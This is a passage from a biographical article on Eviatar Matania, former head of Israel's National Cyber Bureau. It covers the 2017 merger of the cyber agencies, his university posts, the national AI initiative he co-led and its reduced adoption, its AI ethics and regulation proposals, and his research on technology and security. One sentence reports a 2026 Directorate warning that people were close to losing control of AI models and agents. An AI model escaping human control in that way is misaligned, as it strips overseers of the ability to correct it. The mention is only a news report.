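Ynet also mentions an annual budget of NIS 200 million, which is well below the 500 million a year implied by Tabansky's figure and more plausible given the size of the Bureau's known programmes. But Ynet confuses the Bureau with the Authority, so it is unclear whose budget this was.

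The law had not passed when Matania left office. In June 2026 the Comptroller again criticised the lack of binding cyber legislation, this time during the war that began in October 2023, according to Ynet's *Government indifference, exposed databases*. The government has since approved a bill ahead of its first reading in the Knesset, according to Ynet's *State comptroller*.

### The merger and Matania's departure

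On 11 December 2017 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Matania would leave by the end of the year and that it was considering merging the Bureau and the Authority. The government approved the merger six days later, according to Calcalist's *Israel to Merge Two National Cybersecurity Entities* (2017). According to Dombe's *Israel to Unify National Cyber Units* (2017), the new agency took the name of the old umbrella body, the National Cyber Directorate. It combined policy and operations under one head, which was close to what Matania had recommended in January.

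His term ended on 31 December 2017. Neither the announcement, as Kahan reported it, nor the later official statements give a reason. The simplest explanation is that he had served six years, the most the 2011 resolution allowed. The dispute with the security chiefs or the merger may have made Netanyahu less inclined to look for a way to keep him, but there is no evidence that anyone pushed him out. Carmeli stepped down at the same time.

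Netanyahu chose Yigal Unna, 46, to head the merged agency. Unna had spent 29 years in the security services, including Unit 8200, and ran signals intelligence and cyber work at the Shin Bet from 2014 to 2017. He had joined the Bureau only that June, as head of its technologies unit, according to the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *PM Netanyahu to appoint new head of the national cybersecurity agency* (2017). The Shin Bet had lost the argument over the agency, but one of its veterans would now run it. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the Shin Bet or its former staff would now control all of the state's cyber defence, which is an overstatement because the army defends its own networks.

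Some sources date Matania's departure to 2018, probably because of the handover. Unna's appointment still needed Cabinet approval on 31 December, so the merged agency began work in earnest under him in the new year, when Matania also moved to Tel Aviv University.

Yossi Karadi heads the Directorate in 2026. Halperin (2026) reports in *מערך הסייבר מזהיר מנהיגים בעולם* that on 8 October the Directorate warned world leaders that people were close to losing control of AI models and agents, and that Karadi urged the leaders to set "clear sovereign boundaries".

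## Professor at Tel Aviv University and adviser on AI policy since 2018

In 2018 Matania moved to Tel Aviv University's School of Political Science, Government and International Affairs, where he is a full professor. He also heads two master's programmes and the Elrom Center for Air and Space Studies. During his first years of teaching, he and Isaac Ben-Israel drew up a national strategy for artificial intelligence, seeking to repeat what they had done for cyber security, but the government did not adopt it.

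### University posts

Matania was heading the master's programme in Security Studies by October 2020. Ben-Israel had headed it from 2004 to 2007. Students in the programme must take Matania's course on technology, the military and security, according to his Tel Aviv University CV.

Around 2020, Matania was still setting up the second programme, an international one called Cyber Politics and Government. His compulsory course there covers Israel's cyber security industry and institutions. A Tel Aviv University faculty list, apparently for this programme, includes specialists in deterrence, computer security, machine learning, cybercrime and privacy, as well as several people who built the agencies that the students learn about. Amit Ashkenazi was the National Cyber Directorate's legal adviser from 2014 to 2022, and Tal Goldstein, who helped set up the Directorate, co-wrote Matania's 2017 article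 on central cyber authorities. These teachers give students first-hand accounts of how the decisions were made, but they also have a stake in defending those decisions.

Matania also teaches undergraduates about the geopolitics of technology, Israel's national security, and policy and statesmanship.

He probably took over the Elrom Center later than the two programmes, since university biographies from around 2020 and 2021 do not mention the centre. Its *Researchers* page lists a journal editor and the head of a "Great Powers Program" among the staff, so the centre evidently studies rivalry between states as well as aircraft and satellites.

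According to his CV, Matania was an adjunct professor at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government from 2018 to 2021, in charge of the cyber module for public policy students. His course there was called "From Netflix to Stuxnet" (Stuxnet is the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges). Other Tel Aviv University pages still describe the post as current, but the CV is probably right, because it gives an end date and the other pages seem out of date.

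Since 2018 he has also worked as a strategic adviser to technology companies, venture capital funds and senior government officials. His CV lists no clients or projects, so the scale of this work is unknown.

### The national AI initiative

In 2018 Netanyahu asked Ben-Israel and Matania to plan how Israel could become one of the world's top five countries in "intelligent systems" within five years. Ben-Israel recalls the request in *Artificial Intelligence is the Key to Economic Recovery* and says work began that June. Both the target and the method were almost the same as those for cyber security in 2010. About 300 experts from government, the army, universities and industry volunteered, and the two men divided them into 15 working groups. Each group covered a technology, a sector such as health, or a problem that cut across sectors, such as ethics.

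Each group compared Israel with other countries and wrote its own report. Ben-Israel and Matania then combined the conclusions into a plan with three layers:

- **Critical infrastructure** meant computing power, skilled people and data. The plan included supercomputers, a cloud service based in Israel, more AI teaching in schools and universities, and access to government data.
- **Enabling infrastructure** meant cyber protection for AI systems and a light set of rules.
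- **Capacity building** meant closer work between universities and companies, AI in public services, and a few national projects.

One proposal was aimed at academics who leave for industry. New faculty members could keep up to 80 per cent of the rights and royalties from their inventions, with 15 per cent going to the university and 5 per cent to the department.

The national projects were more modest than the overall target. The plan called for a trial of smart traffic lights across one metropolitan area, a system to spot pests and crop diseases early, and tools for monitoring patients at home and sorting emergency cases. A fourth project would use civilian data to help the government prepare for wars, epidemics and natural disasters. In *Harnessing Innovation*, Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman (2020) say that health and transport were chosen because services were under pressure. Israel's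 population was growing by 1.9 per cent a year, compared with an average of 0.54 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Over 40 per cent of Israelis lived on less than 7 per cent of the land.

The plan's cost was NIS 10 billion for research and development over five years, from 2021 to 2026. That is NIS 2 billion a year, the top of the NIS 1–2 billion range of government funding that Globes' *Israel's national AI plan unveiled* had reported from an earlier draft.

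Ben-Israel and Matania also wanted a new AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office to manage the budget, coordinate ministries and companies, and advise the government. They thought that if the government refused to create one, it should reconsider any further spending on AI, because the money might be wasted. Matania's insistence on this probably came from his experience at the Bureau, which had often needed other agencies' consent.

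### What the government did with the plan

The directorate drew the strongest opposition. Members of the initiative's own steering committee from the Council for Higher Education, the Innovation Authority (which funds industrial research) and the Finance Ministry's budget department said that nobody had yet explained why the state needed to intervene in this way. One opponent anonymously told an Israeli newspaper that the directorate would only conflict with existing agencies, which could already work together through Telem, a forum of the public bodies that fund research.

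These officials were defending their own powers and budgets, but their argument had some merit. The Bureau had a gap to fill in 2011, whereas in AI the universities' funder and the Innovation Authority were already paying for research. A new directorate would have had to take over some of their work or duplicate it.

The timing was also bad. Ben-Israel and Matania presented the plan to Netanyahu in June 2019, two months after an election that had produced no government. According to Ben-Israel, Netanyahu told them to wait until he had won the next election, because approval without a budget would achieve nothing. He did not win that election or the following one outright. In February 2020, before the final report was ready, Telem appointed its own committee under Orna Berry. The final report, Ben-Israel and Matania's *The National Initiative For Secured Intelligent Systems* (2020), reached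 the Prime Minister's Office that September.

Berry's committee asked for about half as much money and postponed deciding who would manage the programme. In August 2021 the next government, under Naftali Bennett, approved a first phase in Resolution 212.

| Plan | Money | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Israel and Matania, 2020 | NIS 10 billion over five years | A new directorate in the Prime Minister's Office |
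| Berry committee, 2020 | NIS 5.265 billion over five years | A joint civilian and military body, details left open |
| Resolution 212, 2021 | NIS 550 million for the first of two phases | Three ministries and the Innovation Authority |

The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* also notes that the government's first phase of funding came to 5.5 per cent of what Ben-Israel and Matania had recommended in the earlier reports. The government divided the money among several bodies, which the two had warned against.

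Some of their work survived. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Bery Report* (2023) credits one of the initiative's sub-teams and builds on the initiative's case for high-performance computing. Resolution 212 then included a national supercomputing centre, ten years after Ben-Israel's cyber task force asked for one. It also funded software that can process Hebrew and Arabic.

The two plans differed more on how far the state should direct AI than on AI itself. Ben-Israel later seemed untroubled by losing that argument. At a conference in 2022, he and Berry both described the lack of a single national strategy as an advantage because it made Israel more agile. That view is hard to reconcile with a report subtitled "A National Strategy for Israel". Ben-Israel may have been making the best of the outcome, and his remarks are not evidence of what Matania thought.

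In August 2025, a committee under Jacob Nagel, a retired brigadier general whom Netanyahu had appointed, delivered another national AI report. In *AI and Social Equity*, Yudilevich lists Ben-Israel and Matania's report among the forerunners of the Nagel report and says that all of them call for heavy investment.

### AI ethics and regulation

*Harnessing Innovation* is Matania's main statement on AI policy in English. He wrote it with Ben-Israel and Leehe Friedman, the initiative's coordinator, for a Council of Europe committee that was considering rules for AI. The three wrote in a personal capacity, and the Council published the paper in *Towards Regulation of AI Systems* (2020). Most of the ethical analysis comes from the initiative's working group on ethics and regulation, led by Karine Nahon, so that analysis is better evidence of what Matania endorsed than of what he worked out himself.

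The central argument is that the state should regulate AI as little as it can while still protecting people, because too many rules would slow an industry that Israel relies on for its economy and security. Ben-Israel and colleagues count about 1,400 AI companies in the country. Investment in Israeli AI companies rose from $305 million in 2011 to $4 billion in 2019, when it made up 42 per cent of all investment in Israeli high technology.

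They also explain why AI needs special attention. A system that learns from past decisions can repeat their prejudice on a much larger scale, and people tend to treat its answers as scientific fact. AI also moves moral judgments from doctors and lawyers to engineers, who have less practice making them. They set out six principles: fairness, accountability, human rights (including privacy and personal autonomy), cyber security, safety, and a competitive market.

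The last of these is unusual in a list of ethical principles. The working group included it because a few companies with huge databases could keep newcomers out, and economic power on that scale can turn into political power. Small Israeli firms would benefit from such a rule, but the danger to the public is still real.

Principles can also conflict. For example, members of a minority who refuse to share their medical data protect their privacy, but a system trained without that data may be less accurate for them.

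The working group then matched four kinds of regulation to different levels of risk.

| Kind of regulation | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Medium and high risk | Enforcement comes only after the harm |
| Court rulings under existing law | Medium risk, where the technology's path is unclear | Uncertainty; courts mostly catch obvious harm |
| Professional standards | Low and medium risk | They need the law behind them to be binding |
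| Self-regulation | Low risk, and high risk where technology outpaces the law | No reliable enforcement |

The last row is the hardest to accept because a company selling a dangerous product has the most to lose from restricting it, and the working group itself said that self-regulation favours strong players. The group proposed combining self-regulation with legislation for high-risk uses, so that developers take precautions while lawmakers catch up. That works only if the legislation passes, which can take a long time. Israel's cyber law had still not passed when Matania left office.

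The group designed a two-part tool to help developers regulate themselves. The first part is seven questions about a product, including its possible harm to individuals and the public, its effect on how the state distributes resources, and whether anyone would quickly notice an ethical failure. The second is a "frequency map", a grid of the six principles against the stages of development. Developers fill it in using past failures to see where problems usually start.

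Suppose a company makes software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. A wrong answer could kill someone, and the software allocates a public resource, so the company is clearly in the high-risk group. It collects ten failures of similar products and finds that six began with unrepresentative patient data, so it checks its own data first.

The group's sample map used ten real cases. In one, Amazon tested a program for screening job applicants and found it discriminated against women applying for technical jobs, probably because it had learned from the company's earlier hiring choices. Ten well-known scandals are a poor guide to how often things go wrong, because they leave out failures that nobody noticed. Ben-Israel and colleagues tell each organisation to choose cases relevant to its own product and keep adding new ones. This makes the map more useful, but it also lets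 a company leave out awkward cases.

The working group thought a central AI regulator would be consistent but might impose too much on everyone, while separate regulators could experiment but would lack uniform rules. Its detailed guidelines lean towards using existing authorities, with a mechanism to coordinate them and "sandboxes" in which companies can test products under supervision. Matania had taken a similar approach in cyber security, where he wanted one central body for national defence but left most regulation to the ministries.

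The initiative was less consistent on privacy. The ethics group put it first among the human rights it discussed in detail, but in the main report Ben-Israel and Matania called for the urgent removal of privacy and other regulatory burdens on sharing health data. Hospitals can share data safely with good anonymisation, and the ethics group wanted the privacy regulator to have the money to develop it, but the two texts had different priorities. The main report also stressed that AI needs public trust, but it didn't give citizens much say in how the state would use their data.

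Matania brought his own field, cyber security, into the discussion through the word "Secured" in the initiative's name. The initiative's cyber security group warned that attackers could tamper with an AI system to make it produce false or biased decisions, and could use AI to launch more sophisticated attacks.

He also co-wrote an article for The Next Web in September 2020, arguing that the AI field was shifting from "data" to "knowledge". The ethics group foresaw some later worries, such as a fake film of a leader declaring war. But both pieces appeared two years before ChatGPT, so neither shows what Matania thinks of today's AI agents.

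### Research on technology and security

Much of Matania's academic writing since 2018 is about how technology changes the balance between armies, states and companies. Three of his articles on this subject appeared in *Strategic Assessment*, the journal of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, including "The Elusive Presence of Technology in Israel's Strategic Security Thinking" (2022).

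"By Sling and by Stone" (2021), written with E. Seri-Levy, takes its title from David's victory over the better-armed Goliath. It is about what its subtitle calls "a strategy of technological reduction". Israel's enemies have used cheap rockets and tunnels against its far more advanced army. Such simple weapons can reduce the advantage of expensive technology, although they do not always cancel it. Iron Dome has shot down many of those rockets, but each interceptor costs much more than a rocket.

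In "Behind Mandatory Service in Israel" (2022), Matania traced how the rationale for conscription changed from filling the ranks of a militia to keeping the army technologically superior. His own career illustrates the second reason. Conscription lets the army assess almost every talented 18-year-old before universities and companies can recruit them, and Talpiot depends on that first choice. One objection is that technology units need only a small share of each year's recruits, so this rationale alone hardly justifies conscripting everyone else. Israel also still needed large numbers of soldiers in the war that began in October 2023, when it called up hundreds of thousands of reservists.

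"Tech titans, cyber commons and the war in Ukraine" (2023), which he wrote with the political scientist Udi Sommer, concerns the power of technology companies. The two describe "an incipient shift in international relations". Strong examples from the war are Microsoft's help in defending Ukrainian networks and SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which kept the army connected. A sceptic could reply that governments paid for part of this help and that both companies remain subject to American law, but the two call the shift only incipient. In another article that year, Sommer, Matania and Nir Hassid, now the Elrom Center's journal editor, linked the rise of companies to a change in national security.

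### *Cybermania*

In 2021, Matania and the journalist Amir Rapaport published *Cybermania*, about how Israel became a cyber power. Matania was one of the main figures in that history, and Rapaport was also involved in the industry as the founder of the Cybertech conferences.

In Tel Aviv University's interview *How did Israel become a global cyber-power?*, Matania dates the turning point to 2010, when Netanyahu visited Unit 8200 and was astonished by what its soldiers told him. Netanyahu saw that attackers could reach Israel from anywhere, and that a small country skilled in technology and security could get ahead. The plan that followed brought together security, universities and industry. The state paid for research centres at six universities, directed grants to start-ups, and backed defence projects by former intelligence soldiers.

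To support this, he said that Israel received 40 per cent of the world's private investment in cyber security and had a third of the companies worth over a billion dollars, presumably in that field. Cyber products made up 15 per cent of high-tech exports, which were about half of all exports. That works out at roughly 7.5 per cent of Israel's total exports.

These figures show that the industry was big, but not how much of it the government created. Check Point, one of Israel's best-known security companies, was founded in 1993, and Unit 8200 was training future founders long before the Bureau existed. Government money probably sped up growth that had already begun. Estimating by how much would require comparing the industry before and after 2012, or comparing Israel with a country that had similar talent but no such programme.

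Matania also called the body he headed the first of its kind in the world. Whether it was depends on the definition, because France had opened a national agency for information systems security in 2009. The better argument for calling the Bureau new is its broad mandate, which covered industry and universities as well as defence.

He was more specific about the diplomatic benefits. He said that when Israel signs a cyber defence agreement with Cyprus or Greece, it may not need their help with its own networks but gets something back in other areas, though he did not say what.
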